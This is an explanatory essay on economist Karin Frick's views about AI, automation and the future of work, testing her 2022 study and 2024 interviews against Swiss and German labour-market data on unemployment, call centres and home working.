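# Karin Frick on AI, automation and the future of work

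## Who Karin Frick is and where her views on work are recorded

Karin Frick is an economist and trend researcher at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute (GDI), a Swiss think tank in Rüschlikon near Zurich. She expects machines to take over much of the routine work that people now do for pay, and employers to regroup the remaining tasks into different jobs. She worries less about the technology than about its consequences. In *When the motor came along, horses didn't all of a sudden become extinct* (2024), she told the journalist Bettina Bhend that the main danger is the social system's dependence on earned income. If that income disappeared, she said, there would be "a huge problem".

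A task is a single activity, and a job is the bundle of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Frick has used care work as an example in more than one interview. A hospital carer washes patients, cleans rooms and talks to people who are ill. If a robot takes over the cleaning and the carer keeps the job and spends the extra time at the bedside, that is augmentation, in which a machine does part of a job and the person does the rest better or faster. If the hospital employs fewer carers instead, that is displacement, in which a machine does work that someone used to be paid for and the employer no longer needs that person to do it. The hospital's staffing decision determines which of the two happens. Frick told Bhend that carers would "hopefully" get the extra time.

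### Her career and her institute

Born in 1960, Frick grew up in Liechtenstein and graduated from the University of St. Gallen, a Swiss university known for business and economics. She sat on the GDI's executive board for over 20 years, according to the profile printed with *Is artificial intelligence outstripping us?* (2024), an interview published by the insurer elipsLife. She is also a trustee of zukunft.li, a think tank in Liechtenstein, and a director of an architecture firm, Ritter Schumacher Architekten. An older profile, in Globalance's *Looking ahead to the future*, also lists her earlier posts as editor-in-chief of the institute's quarterly, *GDI Impuls*, and managing director of swissfuture, the Swiss society for futures studies. She has also analysed trends in consumer goods and services for large companies. Her career has been in foresight and consumer research, and neither profile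 mentions work on labour-market statistics.

Her title has changed. *OH!FFICE* (Frick and Gürtler, 2022) lists her as head of the think tank and member of the management. By February 2024 she was Principal Researcher, and her latest dated profile, from November 2024, gives the same title. The contact on the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Future research* page is now Johannes C. Bauer, head of the think tank and member of the executive board.

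The institute owes its name and its land to Gottlieb Duttweiler, the founder of Migros, Switzerland's largest retailer. On Christmas Day 1946, he and his wife Adele transferred their 4.5-hectare estate near Rüschlikon to a foundation called Im Grüene. The foundation's first deed, according to the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Creating Futures*, already included the wish for an international institute for teaching and research on the site. Duttweiler helped lay the foundation stone on 17 February 1962, according to Migros' *Putting people not capital first*, but died before the institute opened in 1963. Its early conferences dealt with practical retail questions, such as late opening hours in 1964 and cashless sales in 1969.

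The foundation still owns the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute (GDI), and Migros helps to finance the foundation. The institute says it operates independently, with support from the Migros Culture Percentage, the retailer's programme of spending on culture and society. Migros calls it a "Migros Group institute" in *GDI*, the announcement that Nico Luchsinger would become the institute's chief executive on 1 July 2026.

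The GDI also sells its work. The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *What we do* lists studies, conferences, innovation strategies and leadership training, and companies can commission a study that sets out future scenarios and options for action. The institute also rents out event rooms, according to Migros' *Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute*. Most of these services are for managers who want to know what to do next. That probably explains why Frick's publications on work are much more about offices, staff and customers than about wages or unemployment rates.

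### The 2022 study

The longest of the four main sources is a study of about 34 pages in German, which Frick wrote with Detlef Gürtler, a senior researcher at the GDI. The Swiss association of office furnishers commissioned the study, which is about the place of work after the Covid-19 pandemic. The catalogue of the ZBW, a German economics library, lists it as grey literature, a term for reports that appear outside journals and commercial publishing.

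Frick and Gürtler held a workshop with 11 other participants and consulted six more experts, all listed in the appendix. At least five of these 17 people came from the furniture trade: three employees of the maker Vitra, the managing director of Haworth's Swiss company, and the president of the association that commissioned the study. The others included the head of an employees' association, staff of the Swiss railways and of the reinsurer Swiss Re, two university researchers and the technology consultant Venkatesh Rao. Quotations from them appear throughout the study and express their own opinions. Frick and Gürtler do not show who wrote which part of the main text, so its claims belong to both of them.

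The authors added press reports and other people's data to what they heard, including Swiss commuting figures and measurements of office occupancy by the Zurich company Locatee. They sorted the material under seven headings, from ecology to regulation. They then drew on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who contrasts a local "space of places", tied to traditional work and identity, with a global "space of flows" that networks hold together. They used this contrast to build three scenarios for companies in 2030: everyone on site, everyone working from anywhere, and a mixture. They describe each scenario using the same guiding questions, such as how to recognise people of high rank and which property to buy today for a gain in ten years.

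Frick and Gürtler attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The closest substitute is a November 2021 survey in which the German digital association Bitkom asked companies about their plans for home working, but plans made during a pandemic are weak evidence about 2030. The study also contains an estimate, given without a calculation, that at least a tenth of commercial floor space in all developed countries would need a new use.

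The furniture association that commissioned the paper seems to have influenced its questions more than its answers. Some parts suit the association very well, such as the suggestion that dealers could plan home offices for customers the way they plan kitchens. Other parts are unlikely to have pleased it. The authors expect the desk and the shelf to become obsolete or shrink to a minor role, and they count traditional office space among the losers of the pandemic.

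The study's date matters more than its client. Its newest dated sources are from November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI (software that produces text, images or code from requests in ordinary language) familiar to the public. The pages on technology are about drones, remotely controlled machines and the metaverse, a shared virtual space. They show what Frick and Gürtler thought about machines and physical work at the time, but they are of little use as evidence of Frick's view of chatbots.

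### The three interviews of 2024

Karin Frick's views on work are recorded in her interviews. Her employer, the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, published one of them, *"Self-thought" will become a quality feature*, on 8 February 2024. It advertised a conference on 13 March about AI and social relationships, so most of the questions are about trust, friendship and communication. Work comes up in a few answers, including one where she remarks on how far a shoe factory could automate its business.

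The auditing and consulting firm PwC Switzerland published the conversation with Bhend. It covers new technology in general, working life and old age, and contains Frick's clearest statement about earned income. To illustrate that bosses can lose out as well as employees, she mentions a research experiment in which managers resisted generative AI because their staff had stopped asking them for advice. She does not name the researchers or the company, so readers cannot check the story or judge how common such cases are.

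The elipsLife interview followed in November 2024, in a series for people who deal with sickness-benefit and accident insurance, which is why the questions cover employees' mental health and who pays when an AI system causes a loss. It covers work more fully than the other interviews, and Frick's answers are darker than those she gave her own institute in February. She speaks of existential fear among employees and says companies have no real answer to what they will need people for.

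The interview with Globalance, a Swiss wealth manager, is older. It has no date, but Frick was still head of the think tank and referred to a book from 2019. She recommended looking at the future as people and machines "working together creatively", and she thought the main social danger was the control of data, which could produce a new class system. She did not mention earned income, which had become central to her argument by 2024, although she still told Bhend that decisions about technology should not be left to a few corporations.

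The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute has continued to discuss jobs with guests. In its *Education is only useful if there is still enough work for everyone* (2025), the economist Daniel Susskind called for radical new solutions in case AI replaces people's jobs. The institute published his views, but they are not necessarily Frick's.

Frick's views on work are informed judgement. None of the four main sources contains a forecasting model or a figure for jobs lost or gained, and no interviewer asked for one or pressed her on how many people would lose their income, or by when. The questions are friendly, and the interviews appeared with organisations that had an event or a service to promote. The lack of figures does not make her wrong, but it means that later employment statistics can test only the direction of her claims, not the size of the change.

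### How she reasons about the future

Frick told elipsLife that the future is unpredictable and called it "a field of possibilities". In her view, everyone who chooses a career or buys a house explores that field implicitly, while researchers explore it explicitly. She also said that the future almost never comes as a surprise, because it grows out of earlier developments and decisions. The two statements are consistent if she means that people can foresee the broad options but not the choice among them.

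Frick sometimes makes predictions and sometimes only says what is possible, even within one answer. She told elipsLife that "artificially intelligent characters" will be part of teams, and that it is "quite conceivable" that the robot will be the boss in certain areas. Her prediction about teams could turn out to be wrong, but only proof that robots cannot manage anyone would count against her claim that a robot boss is conceivable.

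She thinks new technologies usually take decades to establish themselves after their invention. She gave Bhend three conditions for success. Someone must be able to build a business case, or research loses its funding. A technology that needs a whole ecosystem or new infrastructure will spread more slowly than one that works on its own. And people have to use it, which they do when it is convenient. By these criteria a chatbot should spread fast, since it runs on computers and phones that people already own. This need not contradict her remark about decades, because she counts from the invention, and AI research was decades old when ChatGPT appeared. But the rule is then little help in predicting how quickly a finished product will reach the workplace, which is what matters to an employee. In the interviews she does not predict a year for any change in work.

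The rest of her method is historical comparison. She told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute that people will come to treat AI like electricity and notice it only when it fails, and that it will expand what people can conceive of, as the telescope and the microscope did. For regulation, her precedents are nuclear power and biotechnology. When she made the horse comparison in the title of Bhend's interview, she was talking about vinyl records, vegetable gardens and other niches that survive a new technology, and her point was that some people still enjoy riding. The comparison is easily misread as comfort for workers, but although horses survived the car, most of them lost their work. None of the comparisons in the interviews deals with what happened to people who lost paid work to earlier machines. The 2022 study comes closer by comparing online day labourers with the industrial workers of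 the nineteenth century.

Frick told elipsLife that AI is software that learns and answers questions with increasing autonomy, using unstructured data such as running text or speech that nobody has arranged in tables. People used to have to program it, and now they can talk to it. She added that the program continues to evolve by itself, which is imprecise, because the chatbots of 2024 did not retrain themselves in use; their makers trained and released each new version. She also thinks AI is prone to error because it feels no pain and so does not learn from mistakes as people do. But training corrects a model's errors without any pain, so her argument is more relevant to caution and responsibility than to accuracy.

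The definition is broad. In the interviews, her examples range from customer-service chatbots and fraud detection to farm robots, vacuum cleaners and machines that make beds, and she doesn't note the shift from software to machines. A company can give its whole staff a chatbot in an afternoon, but someone has to build, buy and maintain each bed-making robot. By her own rule about infrastructure, the effects should reach office work well before care work.

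## Which work she expects machines to take over

Karin Frick expects machines to take over tasks and hopes they will augment jobs. She expects people to do more of the work that needs social skills, but a company could regroup its jobs exactly as she describes and employ as many people as before or half as many.

### The rule about things and people

In the 2022 study, Frick and Gürtler wrote that machines will do all physical work that consists of working with things, either on their own or under human control. Their examples include sowing fields, inspecting bridges and lifting loads with a crane that someone steers by joystick. They thought people would often still do physical work that involves dealing directly with other people.

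The rule is less informative about employment than it seems, because it describes what is on the building site and only indirectly who gets paid. A crane operator with a joystick still has a job. The examples also include remotely controlled surgery, in which a machine works on a patient. The word "often" allows for this case, but the paper does not explain why surgery should be an exception.

Office work falls outside the rule because it is not physical. Frick and Gürtler thought digital technology was automating administrative work. They imagined that mental work might one day return to the endless conversation of the ancient Greeks, who philosophised on couches while slaves did the physical work. But algorithms would first have to take over all the executing tasks that still fill much of the working day, and they did not expect that within a decade, or by about 2032. This forecast is very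 safe, because it would still come true if algorithms took over nine tenths of those tasks.

### Whether the statements of 2024 fit together

In 2024 Frick spoke about work in general and no longer distinguished between things and people. She told Bhend that machines work more cheaply than people, so companies gain by handing over work that nobody enjoys because it is repetitive, dangerous or unhealthy. Some tasks then disappear from a job and new ones appear. She told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute that "everything that a machine can do will also be done by machines". But she also told Bhend that it makes little sense for technology to replace what humans do extremely well.

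The last two statements conflict when a machine can do something that people also do extremely well, such as programming, but they are compatible if one is a forecast and the other a judgement. Frick made the remark about human strengths when Bhend asked about old people left alone with care robots, and she may have meant that replacing good carers would be foolish, whether or not anyone does it.

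Economists would add an argument that Frick does not make in her interviews, comparative advantage. Even if machines did everything better than people, it would make sense to use scarce machines where their advantage is largest and leave the other tasks to people. That would explain why some human work remains, but it does not guarantee that the work pays a decent wage.

The word "everything" also conflicts with the 2022 study, in which she and Gürtler wrote that companies and individuals will adopt only technical solutions that the people involved accept. She still held this view in 2024. Her claim about machines is therefore best read as describing a tendency that users can slow or stop.

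### The care example

Frick's favourite example shows how far she had moved from the 2022 rule. The robots she described to Bhend would clean, do laundry, make beds and help with personal care. The first three are work on things, but washing a patient is physical work directly with a person, which the old rule would often have left to humans. In the 2024 interviews, she gives machines at least part of this work and leaves conversation to the carer. The two are hard to separate in practice, since carers can talk to patients while they wash them.

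How much patients gain from robots depends on how many carers the hospital keeps. Suppose ten carers work eight hours each and spend three of those hours on tasks that robots could do. The robots free 30 of the ward's 80 hours. If the hospital keeps all ten carers, patients get 30 more hours of attention. If it keeps seven, they work 56 hours and need 50 for the remaining tasks, so patients get six more hours. Frick hopes for the first outcome, but she told elipsLife that the main goal for businesses is always to cut costs, which suggests the second is more likely.

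In a third outcome, robots could make up for a shortage of staff. Frick and Gürtler expected the retirement of the baby boomers to leave gaps in the labour supply by 2030. If a hospital could not fill three of its ten posts and used robots to cover the missing work, no carer would lose a job, but patients would get little extra conversation with staff.

*Welche Berufe durch KI bedroht sind* (Riklin, 2026), a Swiss newspaper article on which occupations AI threatens, says care robots are still a long way off. A carer who visits old people at home has to move through narrow flats, climb stairs, dose medicines correctly and calm people down.

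### Why companies would invest in software

Frick gave elipsLife an economic reason to expect machines to displace workers. Companies want faster and cheaper processes, and they mainly use AI for routine work with large amounts of data. Because the new software learns extremely quickly and people learn slowly, she concluded that it makes economic sense for companies to invest more in the software. But she warned of "enormous socio-political risks" if companies invest more in AI than in human intelligence.

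Once a model has learned something, its maker can copy it for every customer, whereas each new employee has to start again. Frick does not mention this, though it strengthens her argument. But the argument also assumes that software and staff are substitutes. If good software is worth more when skilled people use it, a company that buys it has a reason to train its staff as well. Researchers who ran an experiment on this question argue in the F.A.Z. (2026) that AI's productivity gains depend heavily on who takes up the newest models and how they use them.

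Spending figures fit her argument but don't prove it. *Zukunftssichere Berufe?* (2025), a paper on AI and Swiss jobs by the think tank Avenir Suisse, reports that Swiss companies invested 34 billion francs in information and communication technology in 2022, 30% of all their spending on equipment. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and the figure does not show whether companies spent less on training.

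OpenAI is a clearer example of what Frick predicted, although it sells AI systems and is not a typical employer. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, says in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The heaviest users among AI researchers run up computing bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks by themselves), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The saving may not last, because a company without interns will eventually run short of experienced staff. Stephan Sigrist, a futurist at the Swiss think tank W.I.R.E., told Riklin that it would be fatal to stop training young people just because AI can do their first tasks.

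### AI as colleague and boss

Besides imagining robot colleagues and bosses, Frick told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute that AI could become a slave, coach or friend. Riklin reports that AI systems in many industries already hand out assignments, rate performance and organise the flow of work. Sigrist calls this a new form of management and fears that employees will become assistants to the AI and lose their sense of purpose. These accounts support Frick's remark about bosses, although they describe software rather than robots.

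Her unverified story about managers whose staff turned to generative AI for advice illustrates another way people can lose work to machines. The managers' colleagues stopped needing their work, though nobody had decided to automate it. Kläui and Siegenthaler (2025) describe a similar possibility in *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt*, a study of AI and the Swiss labour market. A secretary uses AI for small marketing jobs that used to go to an agency, so the agency loses work even if it never buys any AI.

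The story also complicates Frick's view that adoption depends on users. The managers objected, but their staff used the technology anyway. Whether a technology spreads depends on who has to accept it, and in some trades that is the customer. The essay *Where will call center workers go?* mentions companies that dismissed their call-centre staff and rehired them soon after, and notes that consumers strongly prefer to deal with humans.

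### Two rival views

Unlike Frick, Sigrist judges how easily work can be automated by how standardised it is. He told Riklin that work with clearly defined procedures is easy to automate. A clerk at a large bank who books invoices and fills in forms is at risk. An office employee in a small firm who prepares the payroll, looks after reception and keeps the boss organised is much safer. The 2022 rule does not distinguish between these two people, because neither does physical work. It also gives the wrong answer for gardeners, at least for now. They work on things, but Riklin expects technology will hardly replace them in the next few years, because robot mowers can handle level lawns but not uneven, crowded ground.

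Sigrist thinks the real risk is the reshaping of work, and he does not expect mass unemployment. Others expect much wider losses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", but HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports continued growth in the Philippines. *Where will call center workers go?* gives the economic case for job losses. A human charges $2 to $10 per call, while an AI agent will cost pennies. Cheaper services often sell more and so create new work, but the number of calls is more or less fixed because people call their bank only when they need to. The same essay says the technology is not good enough yet.

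Forecasts of this kind have failed before. *Mehr Jobs dank Digitalisierung*, published by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, cites an Oxford study that predicted automation would eliminate half of all jobs in the United States. It contrasts that forecast with a 2019 study by KOF, the economic research institute at ETH Zurich, which found that Swiss companies added 1.6 jobs on balance for every 100,000 francs they invested in digital technology. They added 5.8 jobs for highly qualified people and cut 2.3 for people with few qualifications. The gain appeared only when companies bought machines such as robots and 3D printers. This finding counts against reading the rule about things as a forecast of fewer jobs, but the study is older than generative AI.

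The disagreement is about whether new tasks will still need people, as Frick's regrouping requires. If AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as the old ones, employers will have little left to regroup.

### Evidence from Switzerland

The most detailed Swiss test is Kläui and Siegenthaler's study, published by KOF in October 2025. They asked whether occupations that AI affects strongly have done worse since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. To measure exposure, they used an index that American researchers had built from lists of tasks:

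β = (E1 + ½ × (E2 + E3)) / all tasks in the occupation

E1 is the number of tasks that a language model alone can speed up by at least half. E2 and E3 are the numbers of tasks that need additional software or other abilities, such as image processing, for the same speedup. If an occupation has ten tasks, four in E1 and two in E2, its score is 0.5. Application programmers score 0.94 and software developers 0.87, while office and hotel cleaners score 0.008 and caretakers zero.

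The economists then divided occupations into three groups by exposure and compared them using the unemployment register of SECO, the Swiss state secretariat for economic affairs, and a nearly complete collection of online job adverts. Unemployment in the groups had moved in parallel for over ten years but diverged after autumn 2022. By the year to August 2025, unemployment among people aged 20 to 49 had risen about 27% more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Job adverts for the most exposed group had fallen 38% relative to the least exposed, although the economists treat this figure with caution because a smaller gap had already opened in 2020, during the pandemic.

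These differences between occupations do not show how many jobs AI has destroyed overall. Workers who left one occupation may have found jobs in another, and total employment in Switzerland grew by 7.4% between the third quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025. Other causes that hurt programmers more than cleaners after 2022 could also explain part of the gap. Riklin mentions a study by the AI company Anthropic that found only a slight slowdown in the hiring of young workers.

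Still, the study supports Frick's expectation of displacement and weakens her hope for augmentation. In a second test, Kläui and Siegenthaler used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Unemployment rose 16.8% more in occupations with many tasks that people use Claude for. The effect was largest where people use AI as a helper, to check their work or improve a draft with it. Employers may need fewer workers when AI makes each one more productive. Kläui and Siegenthaler add that gains from augmentation could come later or in other occupations, where their data would miss them.

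The results fit neither the 2022 rule nor Sigrist's criterion well. Cleaners and caretakers work on things, yet language models hardly affect their jobs. Unemployment rose especially sharply among programmers, software developers and systems analysts, who do skilled work, while the effects on general office clerks were weaker. The effect on routine office work may be growing. Adverts for sales, administrative and commercial jobs fell by 20% in 2025, according to kmu.admin.ch's *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026).

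Kläui and Siegenthaler attribute the early effects to the speed of adoption. Chatbots are cheap, carry little risk for a company and need hardly any training. This fits Frick's view that people adopt what is convenient.

Company data are more encouraging. economiesuisse's *KI vernichtet Jobs?* (2026) cites a study in which companies that use AI intensively added staff, including beginners. The Swiss edition of PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that headcount grew by 52% at the companies most exposed to AI and by 36% at the least exposed. Successful companies may have more money to spend on AI, so these findings do not prove that AI created the jobs. They also do not contradict the KOF study, because a growing company can hire more people overall but fewer programmers.

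Frick's claim about regrouping has the broadest support. PwC found that the jobs most exposed to AI are adding tasks that need empathy, judgement or creativity 2.5 times as fast as the least exposed. JobCloud's *jobs.ch KI Report* (2026), which analysed millions of job adverts, found that whole occupations are not suddenly disappearing, but the share of entry-level posts in digital knowledge work is falling, and AI tools now help with the research and first analyses that juniors used to do. The Swiss trade union syndicom (2026) commissioned a study of AI in the information and communications industry that reached a similar view of tasks and jobs, but the study asked employees about their work and did not forecast employment.

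### Call centres

Frick saw AI arriving first in customer service, which is now shrinking. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, analyses the firm's global headcount figures. Call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarterly readings without a fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the timing alone cannot show how much of it AI caused.

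The comparison with other office work is stronger evidence. In middle-income countries, call centres and other administrative jobs grew together until ChatGPT appeared; since then only the other jobs have kept growing. Of the call-centre workers who moved to new jobs there, 10.8% reached better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So people do move to other tasks, as Frick expects, but many earn less. The figures also show that work with people is not safe if it is done by telephone or text.

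A loss of 5.3% leaves most of customer support intact. In the Philippines, the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that an AI assistant raised the productivity of support staff by 14%, an example of augmentation. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that better translation may make it easier to trade labour between countries. Frick had told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute that translation might be AI's greatest short-term effect, but she was referring to conversation and did not mention jobs moving abroad.

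### How much office work AI can do

The latest models have made the 2022 distinction between things and people look less useful. For now, the important boundary is between computer work and everything else. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management professor Ethan Mollick judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He explicitly excludes work with the physical world and with other people.

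OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This supports Frick's claim that machines will do whatever they can do, at least inside a company that builds them. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI also says that humans are still central to the work, which fits Frick's idea of regrouped jobs.

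Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, set a harder test by giving models its own employees' work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models averaged 65% in October. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. Even when a model does most of a task well, someone still has to find and fix the rest.

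Epoch's result supports the forecast that algorithms would not take over all executing tasks by about 2032, but that date is more than five years away. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on the shorter tasks in seven months. If progress continues at close to that pace, the forecast could be literally correct in 2032 because algorithms have not taken over a few tasks, even though machines do most of the office work that Frick and Gürtler had in mind.

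## How the 2022 study expects the place and terms of work to change

Frick and Gürtler expected digital technology and the pandemic to make jobs less tied to a single place. Office workers would use different places for different tasks. They suggested the home for communication, a shared workspace near the home for concentration, a central office for working together and a lab for innovation. People would spend fewer hours in the central office, but those hours would matter more, and a manager or an outside firm would have to plan them.

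This claim rests partly on Locatee's measurements at 60 large companies worldwide. In summer 2021 people occupied only 15% of the workplaces, compared with 70% before the pandemic. The 15% figure is evidence that companies could manage with nearly empty offices for a while, but not that they wanted to. The 70% figure may be the better argument for sharing space, because almost a third of the workplaces were empty even before the pandemic.

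Swiss commuting recovered much faster. The share of the working population that commuted fell from 50% in early 2020 to 25% that spring, but had risen to 40% in summer 2021. Large companies' offices are a poor guide to the whole workforce, which also includes nurses, builders and shop assistants.

Frick and Gürtler thought climate targets and costs would both push companies to use existing buildings more intensively and travel less. They expected "decentral business districts" to develop near people's homes, where home workers would also spend more of their money.

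### Castells's two spaces and the three scenarios

Frick and Gürtler applied Manuel Castells's contrast between places and flows to companies. In a "workspace of places", the employer decides where people work, how and on what, as in the industrial age. In a "workspace of flows", these choices depend on productivity, so an employee's experience, contacts and home life can determine where and when they work as much as management can. In Castells's account, capital shapes the space of flows, but Frick and Gürtler give capital little part in their version. They stress individual freedom and say much less about who profits from it.

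In Corporate Revival, the first scenario for 2030, everyone works on site again. A wish for control and clear rules drives the return, and management makes decisions centrally. Titles and company cars mark high rank, and the property worth buying is in prime locations with good public transport. Such companies can recruit only people who can come to the office, so Frick and Gürtler expected them to grow more slowly than average.

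The Super-Gig-Economy scenario is named after the gig economy, in which people are paid for single assignments without lasting employment. In this scenario, everyone works remotely and identifies with projects. Cost savings and the wish for flexibility drive it, and it suits companies that compete for a few experts and have to accept the experts' terms. Its emblems are a Tesla and a Rimowa suitcase, so it evidently describes well-paid experts rather than low-paid gig workers such as bicycle couriers.

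In Work-Game-Balance, some people work on site and others remotely. Teams form around shared subjects and preferences, and status depends on levels, skills and rankings that everyone can see, as in a computer game. Competition for talent and people's enjoyment of the work drive this model. The company has to combine a great deal of personal freedom with a strong central system, but Frick and Gürtler saw potential for fast growth because the work doesn't depend on particular people or rooms.

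The 2022 study used Bitkom's survey of November 2021 to show how many German companies were leaning towards each scenario. The survey matches the scenarios only loosely. For example, a bank that lets its permanent staff work from home all week counts towards the Super-Gig-Economy, although nobody there works by assignment.

### What happened to home working

Bitkom asked about 600 companies similar questions in 2026, and Unternehmen-Heute's *Umfrage* reports the results. These are only roughly comparable with the 2021 plans because the questions were worded differently.

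| Home working at German companies | Plans in November 2021 | Changes since the pandemic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End it completely | just over 25% | 17% |
| Cut it back | just under 50% | 39% |
| Leave it unchanged | 23% | 29% |
| Extend it | 4% | 14% |

In 2021 only 27% of companies wanted to keep or extend home working, but 43% had done so by 2026. The reasons companies give also fit the study, as 63% find it harder to recruit good people without home working and 65% complain that it weakens cohesion, which is an argument for a central office where people meet. Home working may still decline further, since 38% of companies in Bitkom's *Mehr als jedes zweite Unternehmen hat Homeoffice seit Corona zurückgefahren* (2026) want to reduce it further or abolish it.

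In Switzerland, 8.5% of working people did most of their work at home in 2025, according to the Federal Statistical Office's (BFS) labour market overview, *Arbeitsmarktindikatoren 2026* (2026). BFS's *Knapp die Hälfte der Arbeitnehmenden mit flexiblen Arbeitszeiten* (2024) reports that nearly two in five worked from home at least occasionally in 2023. Of the three scenarios, the mixture is clearly the closest to these figures, but most working people there don't work from home at all. Frick and Gürtler wrote of a time when practically everyone would work at home at least one day a week. That may come true for office staff, but not for the whole workforce. In Germany, 35.1% of employees in services work at least partly from home, compared with only 6.2% in retail, according to Retail-News' *Homeoffice bleibt etabliert* (2026).

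Job adverts are a more sensitive measure because they show what employers offer to people they are still trying to recruit. Carter reports in *Switzerland bucks trend with record number of people working from home* that a record 14% of Swiss adverts on the job platform Indeed offered remote or hybrid work in the second quarter of 2025, while large companies elsewhere were ordering staff back to the office. By November 2026, Swiss employers were offering home working less often, above all in IT, and Switzerland had fallen to eighth place in Europe, behind Germany, according to Reich (2026) in *Zurück ins Büro*. Germany's share was also falling, from a peak of 16.8% in April 2023 to 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hesse (2026) in *Indeed*.

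Bargaining power probably explains part of this, since an employer with plenty of applicants has less reason to offer them two days at home. Frick and Gürtler assumed that a shortage of workers would force companies to accommodate employees' wishes. But according to BFS, the share of Swiss employees at companies that had trouble finding qualified staff fell from 40.7% in late 2022 to 36.2% in late 2025. Job adverts for programmers, who can easily work from home, have also fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared.

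German employees with suitable jobs would like to spend about half their working time at home but spend little more than a third there, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026), a foundation close to the trade unions. Its research institute, WSI (2026), found that poor health was twice as common among people who got at least two fewer days a week at home than they wanted. Poor health could be a cause or a result of this shortfall, since people in poor health may have more reason to want to work at home. Still, the gap between what employees want and what they get suggests that many companies have adopted the mixed scenario without the freedom it was supposed to bring.

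### A worldwide labour market

If a job can be done remotely, a company can look for candidates anywhere. Frick and Gürtler expected this to have two consequences, which affect different people.

Companies would fill top remote posts with the best candidates in the world. The study compared this to football, where the Champions League created a European market for star players. A few people would do extremely well, in money or in quality of life, and companies that insisted on attendance would be unable to compete for them.

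For everyone else, jobs would migrate while workers stayed where they were. This idea comes from the economist Branko Milanović, who called a global labour market without physical migration "absolutely new". Suppose a company in Lucerne replaces a bookkeeper paid 7,000 francs a month with one in Lusaka, Zambia, paid 2,500. The company saves 4,500 francs a month, and the new bookkeeper may live very well because prices in Lusaka are much lower. The new bookkeeper also needs no work permit and avoids the dangerous journey that illegal migration can involve. Poor countries would become relatively richer and rich countries relatively poorer. The study says little about the bookkeeper in Lucerne, who loses out.

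Frick and Gürtler also claimed that neither development depends on political decisions, because outsiders can hardly influence where someone logs in to a company network. That goes too far, since tax, social insurance and data protection laws affect whom a company can employ abroad. They themselves expected governments and customers in rich countries to resist if too much income moved away.

Workers are still moving to Swiss jobs in large numbers. BFS reports that 282,000 more foreign workers entered the country than left it between 2020 and 2024. Jobs could still be leaving at the same time, and the growth of outsourcing in the Philippines fits Milanović's idea well. But AI has changed the outlook for such jobs since 2022. If a company can send work to Lusaka as text or speech, it can often give that work to a language model instead, so the boom for the bookkeeper there would be much shorter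 than Milanović's argument implies.

### Working time and protection

Before 2020, people who could work whenever and wherever they liked were mostly at the top of society, as digital nomads, or at the bottom, as online day labourers. Frick and Gürtler argued that the pandemic spread this way of working to the middle. In doing so, the pandemic cut ties that had both restricted and protected employees. They borrowed Karl Marx's idea of "double freedom", that wage workers are free to sell their labour but also "free" of what they would need to work for themselves. They thought today's online day labourers had much smaller problems than nineteenth-century industrial workers, but that these problems still needed solving.

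In spring 2020, companies and employees ignored the rules on working hours and ergonomics at home, and people worked when and where they had to. Frick and Gürtler saw this as evidence that worker protection was weakening. They thought the same could happen to minimum pay, notice periods and sick pay if the law did not adapt. The more varied workplaces become, the harder they are to inspect. Employees can often hardly tell where work ends and leisure begins, and the state cannot check every home office, just as it cannot check hygiene in every private kitchen.

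The argument is convincing for chairs and working hours but weaker for pay. An inspector cannot see whether someone answered emails at eleven at night, but a salary, a dismissal or a refusal of sick pay leaves documents that a court can read, wherever the employee worked. An hourly minimum wage is still hard to enforce if nobody knows how many hours a person worked. The greater danger is that a company treats its workers as self-employed, because many of these protections then no longer apply.

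Technology can help with that, and seven in ten German companies now record working time digitally, according to Bitkom's *7 von 10 Unternehmen erfassen Arbeitszeiten digital* (2026). But a digital record is only as accurate as what people enter, and 80% of companies want to keep trusting employees to manage their own hours.

The Swiss figures show little sign of a general shift towards insecure work. At the end of 2025, 8.5% of employees had fixed-term contracts, almost the same as in 2020. Between 2023 and 2025, the share working on call fell slightly, from 8.3% to 8.1%, and the share with flexible hours fell from 47.7% to 46.3%. Full-time employees worked about 40 hours a week in 2025, nearly an hour less than in 2019. These figures would leave out many gig workers, who may count as self-employed, but they do not suggest that the Super-Gig-Economy is close.

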